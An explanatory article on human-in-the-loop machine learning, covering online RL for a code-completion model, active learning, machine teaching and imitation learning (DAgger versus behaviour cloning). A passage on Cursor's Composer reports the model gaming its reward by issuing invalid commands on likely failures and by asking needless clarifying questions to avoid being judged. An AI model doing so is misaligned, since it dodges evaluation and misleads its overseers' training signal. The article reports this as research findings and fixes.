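# Human-in-the-loop machine learning and who supervises learning systems

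## What it means to have a human in the learning loop

Human-in-the-loop machine learning is a family of methods in which people supply information to a computer system while it is learning. They may label examples, show how to do a task, take over when something goes wrong, approve or block a proposed action, give a score, or say which of two outputs is better. The system changes in response, and its new behavior affects what people contribute next. The *learner* is the system being trained. The *supervisor*, usually a person and sometimes another model, supplies the signal the learner trains on. An *evaluator* is a supervisor who judges what the learner did rather than showing it what to do.

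The idea is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. In the late 1950s John McCarthy proposed the "advice taker", a program that would work out what followed from the facts a person told it. McCarthy and Minsky described it in an MIT progress report as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. *Interactive machine learning* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) proposed a cycle in which users train a classifier, look at its output and correct it. Their tool, Crayons, let people with no training in the field teach a computer to pick out parts of an image by painting over them. About a decade later, *Power to the People*, by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, collected case studies of such systems and argued that researchers had to study the users along with the algorithms, because each influences the other.

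### A learner that trains on keypresses

Autocomplete illustrates the parts of a learning loop that includes a human. The company Cursor makes a code editor with a model called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next change and may show the prediction. The programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company trains Tab by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns through trial and error to get a higher reward.

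Tab is the learner. The *state* is the situation in which it chooses, here the programmer's code at that moment. An *action* is showing a particular suggestion or showing nothing. The *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state, in practice a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. The *reward* is a number that the training system attaches to each action. In Jackson and colleagues' simplified scheme, an accepted suggestion gets a reward of 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25, and showing nothing gets 0.

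These numbers determine when the system should interrupt the programmer. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it has an expected reward of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. A policy that maximises reward therefore shows a suggestion when its chance of acceptance is above 25% and otherwise shows nothing. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on other factors, including the size of the suggestion.

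A *training update* then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, so that well-rewarded actions become more probable. For a single choice like this one, the standard formula is

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π_θ(a | s) ]

where J is the average reward, R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to that action. For each action the learner took, the update finds the change in parameters that would make the action more probable and moves that way in proportion to the reward, or the opposite way if the reward was negative.

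The formula averages over actions drawn from the *current* policy. After an update, the old keypresses are reactions to a policy that is no longer in use, so Cursor has to release the new version and collect keypresses again. Data from situations that the learner's current behaviour produced is called *on-policy data*. One round took Cursor 1.5 to 2 hours, for a model handling more than 400 million requests a day. The resulting version made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

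### The same product with a fixed dataset

Cursor could have used *offline labelling* instead, collecting all the human judgements before training, on cases the learner did not influence. It would gather many code fragments, pay programmers to write what should come next in each, and freeze the collection. It would then train the model to reproduce those answers, test it on fragments it had held back, and release it. The programmers would not see the model's output while labelling, and the company could reuse their answers whenever it retrained. According to Jackson and colleagues, most providers of language models use static datasets or paid labellers and release a new model every few months.

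In a learning loop, the current policy takes an action in a given state. A person sees all or part of the result and reacts. Software turns the reaction into a training signal and uses it to update the policy. The updated policy then produces the next batch of cases.

The cycle can be slow and laborious. Amershi and colleagues describe a project in which machine-learning specialists grouped protein structures and met with biochemists, who objected that two proteins did not belong together or that a cluster was too small. The specialists then recomputed everything for the next meeting. They later built algorithms that let people explore many groupings in a single sitting.

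### What the loop changes

A learner inside the loop partly determines which cases people see. Users can mark a message as junk if a spam filter lets it through, but they usually don't look at messages the filter diverts to the spam folder. Theorists call this one-sided feedback *apple tasting*, and *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) gives spam filtering as a common example. In the protocol in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner predicts 1 or 0 for each case. It receives the true label if it predicted 1; otherwise it receives nothing and enters a placeholder in its history.

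Suppose a filter wrongly treats all mail from a user's new employer as spam. Someone labelling a fixed sample of mail would read those messages anyway, but in the loop nobody does, so the error can persist indefinitely unless the filter sometimes lets doubtful mail through. One-sided feedback like this does not always prevent learning. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that if a class of rules can be learned in the easiest standard setting, where the correct label is revealed after every prediction, a deterministic algorithm can also learn it from one-sided feedback.

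The cases also change as the learner improves. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained game-playing agents on a reward that a second model had learned from human judgements about short clips of play. When they gathered all the judgements at the start of training, the agents sometimes behaved bizarrely. In the table-tennis game Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys. The second model had captured only part of the true reward, because the agent's play had moved on to situations that the early judgements did not cover. A difference between the cases a system trained on and the cases it meets is called *distribution shift*, and it can be especially harmful for learners that copy demonstrations.

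People adjust to the learner they are training. Crayons users added paint where the classifier had just failed, such as at the edges of a hand, and most of them said they were looking for the misclassified parts. This is an efficient use of effort, but the resulting data is a sample of one classifier's mistakes at one moment, so it is a poor guide to how common each kind of case is. Amershi and colleagues also describe the Wekinator, which musicians use to build instruments that turn gestures into sound. Students using it learned to give cleaner examples, and some changed what they were trying to build to suit what the learner could do. A professional cellist training it to recognise her gestures found that her bowing was less precise than she had believed.

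This makes success harder to measure. A user who paints over an error improves the outline on the current image, but *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) treats whether the learner will do better on later images as a separate question. Users' impressions may not answer that question either. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) reports that the act of giving feedback affects how accurate and trustworthy people find a model.

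Finally, the learner's output helps to cause the human reactions it is trained on, whereas the labels in a fixed dataset stay the same whatever the learner does. Training reinforces anything that brings a better reaction, including ways of avoiding judgement. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, gives two examples from Composer, a Cursor model that edits files and runs commands. Cursor updates the model from user responses as often as every five hours. Engineers at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a failed attempt could be penalised and an invalid command could not. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. The engineers fixed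 the first problem by counting invalid commands as negative examples and the second by changing the reward.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real use, where users are trying to get something done, than in simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. The argument has some merit, and a comparison test on users showed modest gains: Composer's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But the company's monitoring, rather than users' reactions, caught the flood of clarifying questions. Users can only penalise what they notice, and some evaluators can be misled.

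### The forms that supervision takes

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and sorts human feedback along nine dimensions. These include whether people volunteer the feedback or give it on request, and whether it concerns behaviour they have observed. Six forms of supervision recur across the field.

| What the person gives | Who usually starts the exchange | Before or after the learner's action | How the signal is used |
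|---|---|---|---|
| Label: the right answer for a case | The designers or the learner ask; users sometimes correct a prediction unasked | Usually before | The learner trains to reproduce the answer |
| Demonstration: a record of the supervisor doing the task | The designers ask | Before, or independently of any action | The learner copies the actions, or infers a reward from them |
| Intervention: the supervisor takes control | The supervisor | During the task, to prevent or repair a failure | The learner copies the repair; the takeover can also count against what came before it |
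| Approval: a yes or no to a proposed action | The learner proposes and waits | Before the action takes effect | The answer permits or blocks the action, and may also serve as a training label |
| Score: praise, criticism or a rating | Either side | After | It serves as a reward, or as data for a model that predicts rewards |
| Comparison: which of two outputs is better | The system presents a pair | After both outputs exist | It trains a *reward model*, which predicts human judgements and then trains the learner |

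What silence means depends on whether the system or the user starts the exchange. If the system asks for a rating, its designers know how it chose the case. If users can press a thumbs-up button whenever they like, they choose the cases, and as Metz and colleagues note, a press probably signals an unusually strong opinion. Many answers draw no press, which could mean that users were satisfied or indifferent. In *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, Cui, Koppol and colleagues (2021) cite evidence that treating silence as approval can speed up learning, but they expect its meaning to vary by domain.

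The forms of feedback also differ in how closely they depend on the learner's behaviour. Scores and comparisons normally concern things the learner has done. A demonstration, as *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines it, does not start from any particular behaviour of the learner, whereas a correction must improve on a flawed attempt. Interventions are harder to interpret than corrections made afterwards because, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, after a takeover one can only estimate what the learner would have gone on to do.

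### Who controls the learning, and who decides

In a 2023 review, Eduardo Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues divide the field by who controls the learning process. In *active learning*, the system has control and selects the examples it asks people about. In *interactive machine learning*, people and the system share control, as when a Crayons user sees a result and chooses what to fix. In *machine teaching*, a person who knows the subject has control, breaks the problem into parts, and decides what knowledge to convey.

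Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, focus on who makes the final decision. Someone who flags an unsuitable video on a recommendation service is advising the system, which still decides what to show. When a doctor prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's injured knee, software may warn her about the diabetes. She may change the prescription or respond that relieving acute pain matters more, but the decision is hers, and she could make it without software. They would keep "human-in-the-loop" for the recommendation service and call the doctor's case "AI-in-the-loop". They contend that several systems now labelled human-in-the-loop should be called AI-in-the-loop.

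The choice of name affects how one tests the system. Accuracy is a reasonable measure of a recommender. A study of the doctor's software has to compare her practice as a whole with and without the AI, to find out whether patients do better and whether she needed it in the first place. Natarajan and colleagues add that one kind of system often contains the other. For example, checking for drug interactions is defined well enough to automate, but the general diagnosis around it is not.

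Their division is useful but leaves out whether the person's decision also trains the system. A programmer using Cursor Tab decides whether to accept each suggestion, so Tab is AI-in-the-loop by their test. But Cursor also uses that decision, along with those of other users, as a reward signal to train Tab, which affects what it suggests next week.

### Teaching and oversight

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the use of "human in the loop" as a reassurance about automated decisions in areas such as health care and finance. They accept that interactive machine learning contains a loop, since human feedback changes the machine, but insist that "learning loops are not designed to provide oversight." Deployed decision systems mostly apply a model whose training is over, and a person who reviews the output may teach it nothing. Wilson and colleagues advise readers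 to ask whether the human is present during training or during decisions and, if during decisions, what evidence shows that the human makes a difference. They cite a review of over a hundred studies in which Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, with losses concentrated in decision tasks.

They also hold that interactive learning systems are nowhere near deployment in consequential settings. Composer is a possible exception, because it changes several times a day while it writes code for real users, although the stakes are lower in a code editor than in a hospital. Their main point still holds. Teaching changes what a learner tends to do in future. A low score for a file that Composer has already deleted may make the next deletion less likely, but it doesn't restore the file. Oversight concerns the action at hand,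 and it requires someone who sees the action in time, can recognise that it is wrong and has the power to stop it.

Some signals mainly teach the learner, while others mainly prevent harm. Choosing the better of two recorded attempts teaches a robot something but doesn't prevent any harm. An emergency stop does prevent harm, but Kaufmann and colleagues class it as only a supplement to other feedback, because stops are infrequent and do not show what the learner should have done instead. Approval can do both. Wilson and colleagues distinguish machines that act unless someone halts them from machines that wait for a positive instruction. This distinction matters a lot for approval because, if the supervisor looks away, the first kind carries on unchecked while the second does nothing.

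## Letting the learner choose which examples people label

Unlabelled data is often easy to collect but expensive to label. A hospital may hold a million scans but have only one radiologist free for an afternoon to label them. *Active learning* tries to make good use of that time by letting the learner choose which scans the radiologist labels.

The usual version starts from a *pool*, a large collection of unlabelled cases, and works in rounds. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, used a typical set-up to sort short texts such as film reviews into categories:

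1. Train: people label a small random sample (2.5% of the pool in these experiments), and the model trains on it.
2. Score: the model makes a prediction for every case left in the pool, and a formula turns each prediction into an estimate of how useful a label would be.
3. Query: people label the highest-scoring cases.
4. Retrain: the model trains again with the new labels included, and the cycle returns to step 2 until the labelling budget runs out.

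Researchers mostly simulate step 3. They take a dataset that people have already labelled, hide the labels, and reveal each one when the learner asks for it. This makes experiments cheap, but it leaves out annotators who get tired or change their standards between rounds.

### Scoring the pool

*Uncertainty sampling* picks the cases on which the model's prediction is least certain. If P(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to label y for case x, there are three common ways to measure this, which *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) sets out:

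- Least confidence: pick the case with the highest 1 − P(y₁ | x), where y₁ is the most probable label.
- Margin: pick the case with the smallest P(y₁ | x) − P(y₂ | x), the gap between the two most probable labels.
- Entropy: pick the case with the highest −Σ P(y | x) log P(y | x), summing over all the labels.

Suppose a model sorts messages into three folders. It gives message A probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%, and message B 40%, 30% and 30%. The margin rule selects A, because its top two folders are almost tied. Least confidence selects B (0.60 against 0.50 for A), and so does entropy (1.57 bits against 1.07). With only two labels, all three rules select the same case, the one whose probability is nearest 50%. Lewis and Gale proposed selecting that case in 1994.

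*Query by committee* trains several models and picks the cases on which they disagree. *Rule Writing or Annotation* traces the idea to Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky in 1992. Lowell and colleagues trained ten models, each on a different random resampling of the labelled data, and for text classification they scored disagreement as

D(x) = (1/C) Σ_c Σ_y P_c(y | x) log [ P_c(y | x) / P̄(y | x) ]

where C is the number of models, P_c is the prediction of model c, and P̄ is the average prediction. D is zero when all the models give the same probabilities.

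A committee can distinguish two situations that a single model cannot. If all ten models give a message a 50% chance of being spam, the average is 50% and D is 0. If five models give another message a 99% chance and five give it 1%, the average is still 50%, but D is about 0.92 bits. The first message may simply be ambiguous. For the second, the labels collected so far are compatible with conflicting rules, so a new label could help decide between them.

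### Finding a cut-off when some answers are wrong

Letting the learner choose which examples people label can greatly reduce the number of labels it needs. Suppose 1,000 photographs are sorted from sharpest to most blurred, and the learner has to find the point where a person stops judging them usable. If the photographs to label were picked at random, the learner would need almost all the labels to be sure of the exact point. With binary search, it has the person label the middle photograph, discards the half that cannot contain the cut-off, and repeats. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, about ten labels are enough.

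Suppose that each answer is wrong 10% of the time. One wrong answer makes the search discard the half that contains the cut-off, and no later question can recover it. The chance that all ten answers are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

An obvious remedy is to put each question to five people and take the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.9⁵ + 5(0.9⁴)(0.1) + 10(0.9³)(0.1²) ≈ 0.991

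and all ten majorities are right about 92% of the time, at a cost of 50 labels. Stopping each vote as soon as three people agree gives the same reliability for about 33 labels on average.

Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, instead describe a method that never discards a possible position of the cut-off. It keeps a probability for each one and asks about the median. With a 10% error rate, each answer multiplies the probabilities on the side it favours by 1.8 and those on the other side by 0.2. A wrong answer lowers the true position's probability, but later answers can raise it again. A bound they quote for a fixed error rate works out at about 32 queries on average for the same 92%.

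All of this arithmetic assumes that people err independently. If everyone instead gets the same one in ten photographs wrong, the majority of five people is wrong as often as one person would be, and the search is back to a 35% chance of success while using five times as many answers. Weighting people by their estimated reliability doesn't help either if they all make the same mistake.

Real errors usually fall somewhere between these extremes. For *dopanim*, Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2024) had 20 people label about 10,500 photographs of animals from 15 classes, selected to include groups of animals that look alike. Individual labels were right 67% of the time, and the majority vote of about five labels was right 81% of the time. If the wrong answers had been independent and spread evenly over the other 14 classes, the vote would have been right about 95% of the time. But people mostly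 mistook an animal for one of its look-alikes, so their errors tended to coincide.

Replacing the people with language models does not guarantee that labeling errors will be independent. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, used two models, each set up in two ways, to label German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. On comments about border control, all four versions labeled comments hostile more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points, so a vote among the four would have kept the error.

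### Hard for the learner, hard for people

Assuming a constant 10% error rate probably makes binary search look better than it would be in practice. As Gretta and Price point out, comparisons get harder near the cut-off, where the last few questions of the search fall. But a mistake at that stage moves the answer by only a place or two, so their version of the problem accepts any point close enough to the target.

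Uncertainty sampling also tends to select examples near the boundary between categories. *Interactive Learning from Multiple Noisy Labels* (2016) simulated annotators who disagreed more about such examples, but left open whether real annotators do. Some evidence now suggests that they do. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) compared crowd workers' labels with experts' labels on borderline ads from Google's work on detecting unsafe advertisements. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Crowd workers' agreement with experts was 0.59 on an easier task and 0.41 on a harder one, while experts' agreement with each other was 0.81 and 0.78.

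Borderline cases also take longer to label. Herde and colleagues found that people needed almost a second more for each image that uncertainty sampling picked than for a random one, so counting labels overstates how much time the method saves. Uncertainty sampling still gave higher accuracy than random selection for the same number of labels. But the researchers trained the model on verified labels, so any extra mistakes people made on the harder images did not lower its accuracy.

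A bigger difficulty is that a model can be confidently wrong. The writer of one comment in Hakimi and colleagues' test set spoke of taking people as they are, then added *Leitkultur*, a loaded term for cultural assimilation, with an emoji that signals sarcasm. It is hard to tell whether the writer was mocking assimilation or tolerance. Despite this ambiguity, classifiers trained on three different sources of labels all misread the comment in the same way, with around 90% confidence, so uncertainty sampling would pass over comments like it. Classifiers trained on language models' labels made 11–39% of their mistakes with more than 90% confidence, compared with 2–14% for those trained on human labels.

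### A sample that suits one model

Like the corrections that Crayons users made, the examples a learner selects poorly represent the data they came from. Fewer than 1% of ads in Google's production traffic are clickbait, whereas about 40% of the examples in Krause and Chang's final selected sets belonged to the category they were looking for. This helps with training because it gives the model many examples of a rare category. But such a set can't be used to estimate how often a classifier will be right on ordinary ads. Krause and Chang also tested their models on selected examples, so their scores measure performance on confusing ads.

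An unbiased test needs a separate random sample. Lowell and colleagues argue that checking whether active learning saves any labels requires labeling a fairly large number of randomly chosen examples, which defeats the purpose of using it.

Their other concern is that labelled datasets tend to stay in use longer than the models that selected them. They had three kinds of text classifier each choose training data, then trained every classifier on its own choices and on the others'. Active learning beat random selection in 60.9% of comparisons when the same model chose the data and trained on it, but in only 37.5% when a different model trained on it. On film reviews, with a fifth of the pool labelled, one neural network was 67.2% accurate after training on random examples, 67.0% after training on examples it had chosen, and 65.1% after training on examples chosen by a support vector machine,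 a simpler type of classifier. The lower accuracy may arise because a review near one model's decision boundary can be an easy case for another.

Results were better for finding names of people, places and organisations in text, where actively chosen data gave consistent gains even after a change of model. For text classification, at least one selection rule beat random selection in 75% of the combinations of dataset, model and training-set size. But the best rule varied, and a practitioner has to choose one before having the labels that would show which is best.

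### Machine teaching

In machine teaching, as *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (2020) describes it, the teacher chooses the examples instead of just answering the learner's questions. The teacher looks for a small set that will lead the learner to the right answer.

In *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) compare three ways of choosing examples for a learner that must locate a cut-off between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. The learner needs on the order of 1,000 labels if the examples are random and about ten if it chooses them. If a teacher chooses them, two are enough, one just below the cut-off and one just above, even for greater precision.

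In general the teacher looks for a training set D that minimises

TeachingRisk(θ̂) + η · TeachingCost(D)

where θ̂ is the model that the learner will produce from D. The risk measures how far this model is from what the teacher wants, the cost is often just the number of examples, and η sets the balance between them.

Since θ̂ depends on the learning algorithm, a good teaching set for one learner can fail with another. Suppose a teacher wants a learner to multiply its input by 2. For ordinary least squares, a single example with input 1 and output 2 is enough. Ridge regression shrinks its estimates towards zero, and with a shrinkage setting of 0.5 it would learn to multiply by 1.33 from the same example. A teacher who knows the setting can give a false output of 3, and the learner will then learn to multiply by 2. The same mathematics describes an attack in which a spammer sends emails designed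 to shift a spam filter's threshold.

People rarely know a learner this well, and they aren't always good at choosing examples. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the machine could coach them, for instance by showing that a cut-off at 0.3 is best taught with examples at 0.29 and 0.31. An important advantage of human teachers over uncertainty sampling is that they can supply a case that the model gets wrong with high confidence, or write one if the pool doesn't contain it.

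### Tests on language models

*Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), a survey of language-technology practitioners, found that they still considered active learning relevant, but complicated set-up, poor tools and doubts about the savings held them back. Recent experiments give some support to these doubts.

Krause and Chang report the largest savings. They fine-tuned two small language models on about 100,000 crowd labels and, separately, on 250 to 450 selected examples labelled by experts. Switching to the expert-labelled examples raised the larger model's agreement with experts from 0.36 to 0.56 on the easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on the harder one. The smaller model hardly changed on either. However, the switch changed the labellers as well as the examples, and the experiment didn't include a set of randomly chosen ads labelled by experts. Selection probably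 mattered, since 450 random ads would include fewer than five clickbait ads, but the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from selection.

In a more direct comparison, *LLM on a Budget* (2025) trained small classifiers to reproduce a large language model's labels and found that a randomised form of uncertainty sampling needed up to 80% fewer examples than random selection.

Hakimi and colleagues found much less benefit. They tried four selection rules on four classifiers, with labels from people and from language models, and no rule reliably beat random selection. Entropy did best in 11 of 12 comparisons, but only slightly. With human labels, its average score across the rounds was 0.658, compared with 0.647 for random selection. One likely reason is that another language model had already cut about 278,000 comments down to the 26,000 that concerned immigration, so much of the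 search for useful examples was finished before active learning began. There is also less reason to select examples when labels are cheap. GPT-5.2 labelled the entire filtered pool for $28, while 530 human labels cost $44.

*High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model* (2026), a theoretical analysis, fits this pattern. It finds that active selection helps most when the pool is much larger than the labelling budget. Google was choosing a few hundred ads from an enormous stream, whereas Hakimi and colleagues' learner chose up to 530 of 3,800 human-labelled comments. Random selection is also hard to beat when the learner chooses which pairs of its outputs to send for comparison. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues used other models as the judges and found no reliable gain over random selection from a method that took about 20 times as long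 per cycle.

The selection rule can matter a great deal, however. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained language models on mathematics problems but could obtain the correct answer for only 20% of them. For the rest, the training system treated the model's own most common answer as correct. Entropy selection, which picks the problems where the model's answers vary most for labeling, did about as well as random selection. With the largest model, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 36.9% for entropy and 35.5% for random. With the two smaller models, entropy was slightly worse than random.

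This is the problem of shared errors again, with one model's repeated attempts in place of five people. If every attempt gives the same wrong answer, entropy is zero, so the system never asks for the correct answer and goes on rewarding the mistake. Wang and colleagues instead measured how much a correct answer would change the training signal,

s = ‖A − Ã‖

where A lists the credit that each attempt would receive under the correct answer and Ã the credit under the most common one. Computing s requires the correct answer, so they trained small classifiers to predict it in advance. Their method reached 43.6% with the largest model, close to the 44.6% that came from having every correct answer.

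Only part of that gain comes from better queries, because the method also drops problems it has no budget to check if their most common answer looks unreliable. When Wang and colleagues selected problems by the true value of s but trained on the most common answer for all the others, accuracy was 39.5%.

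## Demonstrations given in the situations the learner reaches

In active learning, the learner picks from an existing pool of cases. A learner that drives a car or writes software creates its own cases, because each action changes the situation it faces next. One mistake can lead it into a situation that no demonstration covered.

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*. A supervisor, whom this field usually calls the expert, performs the task while software records each state and the action the expert chose in it. The learner then trains on these pairs as labelled examples, with the state as the input and the action as the label. This is a form of offline labelling, since the expert finishes before the learner starts.

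Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, tried cloning on the racing game Super Tux Kart. A person drove laps of a track that floats in space, and a linear model learned to predict the joystick position from a 25-by-19-pixel version of the screen. The model's kart kept falling off the track. More laps of demonstrations didn't help, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The learner often got stuck against obstacles because the demonstrations didn't show how to get out of that position.

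### How small errors compound

Suppose a task lasts T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the cloned policy's error rate, the probability that it chooses a different action from the expert in the states that the *expert* visits. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost, π is the learner's policy and π* is the expert's. The learner makes its first mistake at any given step with probability ε at most, on average. It may then be in an unfamiliar state, and in the worst case every later step goes wrong too, at a cost of up to T. This can begin at any of T steps, which gives T × ε × T.

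With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, so it doesn't even rule out a failure at every step. A sequence-prediction example that Ross and colleagues take from Kääriäinen is less extreme. Suppose a learner has to produce the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, predicting each symbol from the one before, and gets 1% of predictions wrong. During training the previous symbol is always correct, so the learner should make one mistake in 100 symbols. In use, the previous symbol is its own output. After one slip it goes on alternating, but out of step, and every symbol is wrong until a second slip puts it right. The chance that symbol number t is wrong is (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t)/2, which is 1% for the first symbol, 32% for the 50th and 43% for the 100th. Adding these up gives the expected number of mistakes:

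T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

For T = 100 this is 28.7 mistakes, compared with the one expected from the training error. The quadratic growth is easier to see at a lower error rate. With ε = 0.001, doubling the length from 100 symbols to 200 raises the expected number of mistakes from 4.7 to 17.7.

### DAgger, line by line

Ross and colleagues' remedy is to have the expert label the states that the learner reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

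1. Start with an empty dataset D and any initial policy π̂₁.
2. In round i, form the mixed policy π_i = β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i. At each step the expert chooses the action with probability β_i, and otherwise the learner does.
3. Run this mixed policy on the task and record the states it visits.
4. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states. The answer is only a label, and does not change what happened in the run.
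5. Add the new pairs of states and expert actions to D, keeping everything from earlier rounds.
6. Train the next policy, π̂_{i+1}, on the whole of D and return to step 2.
7. After N rounds, keep whichever policy performs best in validation.

Normally the expert's share of control, β, is 1 in the first round, so that round consists of plain demonstrations. In the simplest version, β is 0 from then on and the learner has full control. The expert's share can also shrink gradually. On Mario, halving it each round worked slightly better than dropping it straight to 0, with an average distance of 3,030 per stage against 2,980, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300. Ross and colleagues suggest that when the learner had full control in the early rounds, it produced a lot of data in which Mario was stuck in the same place.

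On the kart track, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. The kart almost never fell off after five rounds, and never after 15. DAgger helped much less in a test on handwritten words, raising accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. The learner used its guess at one letter to help read the next, but that guess was only a small part of the input, so a wrong one did limited damage.

### The cost of recovering from a mistake

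The theory behind DAgger uses an error rate measured in different states. If a policy disagrees with the expert at rate ε in the states that it reaches *itself*, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To prove this, one compares a run in which the learner acts throughout with a run in which the expert takes over for the last step, then for the last two, and so on. Each comparison changes a single action. That action differs from the expert's with probability ε on average, and costs at most u when it does. There are T comparisons.

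On a wide road, an expert who takes over after a bad turn of the wheel can straighten the car within a few steps. If the bad turn adds at most 3 to the cost (u = 3), a 1% error rate over 100 steps adds at most 3 in total, compared with the bound of 100 for cloning. On a cliff road, the same turn may send the car over the edge, which the expert can't undo. Then u is close to T, so uTε is close to T²ε and the advantage over cloning disappears.

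The two values of ε also need not be equal. DAgger's error rate covers all the pooled states, including unusual ones from early rounds, which may be harder to fit than the states in an expert's clean laps. The guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT and an expert share whose average approaches zero over time.

### Is cloning really so bad?

For more than a decade, these bounds were the main theoretical argument for interactive demonstrations. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that cloning can do much better than the bounds suggest.

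Their argument uses the chance that a run contains any mistake instead of the error rate per step. Until their first disagreement, the learner and the expert take the same actions and reach the same states, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is the same whether one follows the expert's path or the learner's. Distribution shift cannot increase this chance. If it is p, and the maximum reward for a run is R, the learner loses at most pR on average.

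This doesn't rescue the learner in the alternating sequence, where p is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. But Foster and colleagues prove that with enough demonstrations p becomes small, and that the number needed does not have to grow with the length of the task. The learner has to minimise the *logarithmic loss*,

Σ log(1/π(a | s))

summed over every recorded state s and expert action a. The loss is large when the learner gave the expert's action a low probability. Language models already train this way. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

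reward lost ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. T does not appear. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = T and the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T². The matching guarantee for DAgger is proportional to uT · log|Π|/n, which is no better unless u is well below 1.

They also prove a limit on interactive methods. They construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which recovering from a mistake reduces total reward by at most 1. Even on this problem, every algorithm, interactive or not, must lose reward in proportion to T/n in the worst case. So no interactive method can improve on log-loss cloning in general without further assumptions.

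The result depends on two main conditions. The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly (*realizability*), and it must use the same parameters at every step, as neural networks usually do (*parameter sharing*). A learner with a separate policy for each step has far more to learn, so log|Π| grows with T, cloning's error is quadratic in T again, and DAgger can beat it. But Foster and colleagues point out that almost all practical work uses parameter sharing.

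Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. When they lengthened runs from 50 to 500 steps for a simulated walking figure and the Atari game BeamRider, the cloned policies did not fall further behind the expert. Performance did get worse with length in a task of closing brackets in the right order, but longer sequences also required a more complex policy. In every case the learner had the same network architecture as the expert, so realizability held by design.

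Foster and colleagues expect interaction to help in practice, and describe several ways it could. In one example, the expert's first move is complicated and random, and the second is a simple correction. A cloner has to copy the complicated move, while DAgger can get it wrong and learn the correction. An expert could also report how much worse each alternative action would be, or a learner could deliberately visit a state that reveals which policy the expert is following, which DAgger does not do. They admit that these examples are somewhat contrived, and leave a detailed study of *misspecification*, where the learner cannot represent the expert, for later work.

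### When the learner cannot copy the expert

Misspecification is probably the most common of these situations. A linear rule applied to a few hundred pixels can hardly reproduce a person's driving, which may be part of why extra laps didn't help the kart. As *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) notes, neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove this kind of error. But the choice of training data can affect where the error falls, and a learner does better if it is right in the situations it will actually meet.

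*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) compares labels on the expert's own runs with labels on states the learner reached. A robot arm pushes objects aside until it can grasp a target, often blocking the camera's view. The expert was a policy trained in simulation with access to every object's position. The learner had only the camera's view, in which situations that required different actions could look the same. With 26,373 labels from the expert's runs, the learner succeeded in 66.7% of simulated test scenes. With the same number of labels on states it had reached, it succeeded in 87.8%. With 111,555 labels, cloning the expert's runs reached only 78.8%, while DAgger reached 90.7%. Nearly all of DAgger's gain came in the first round after cloning, and the two later rounds added about two points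 each.

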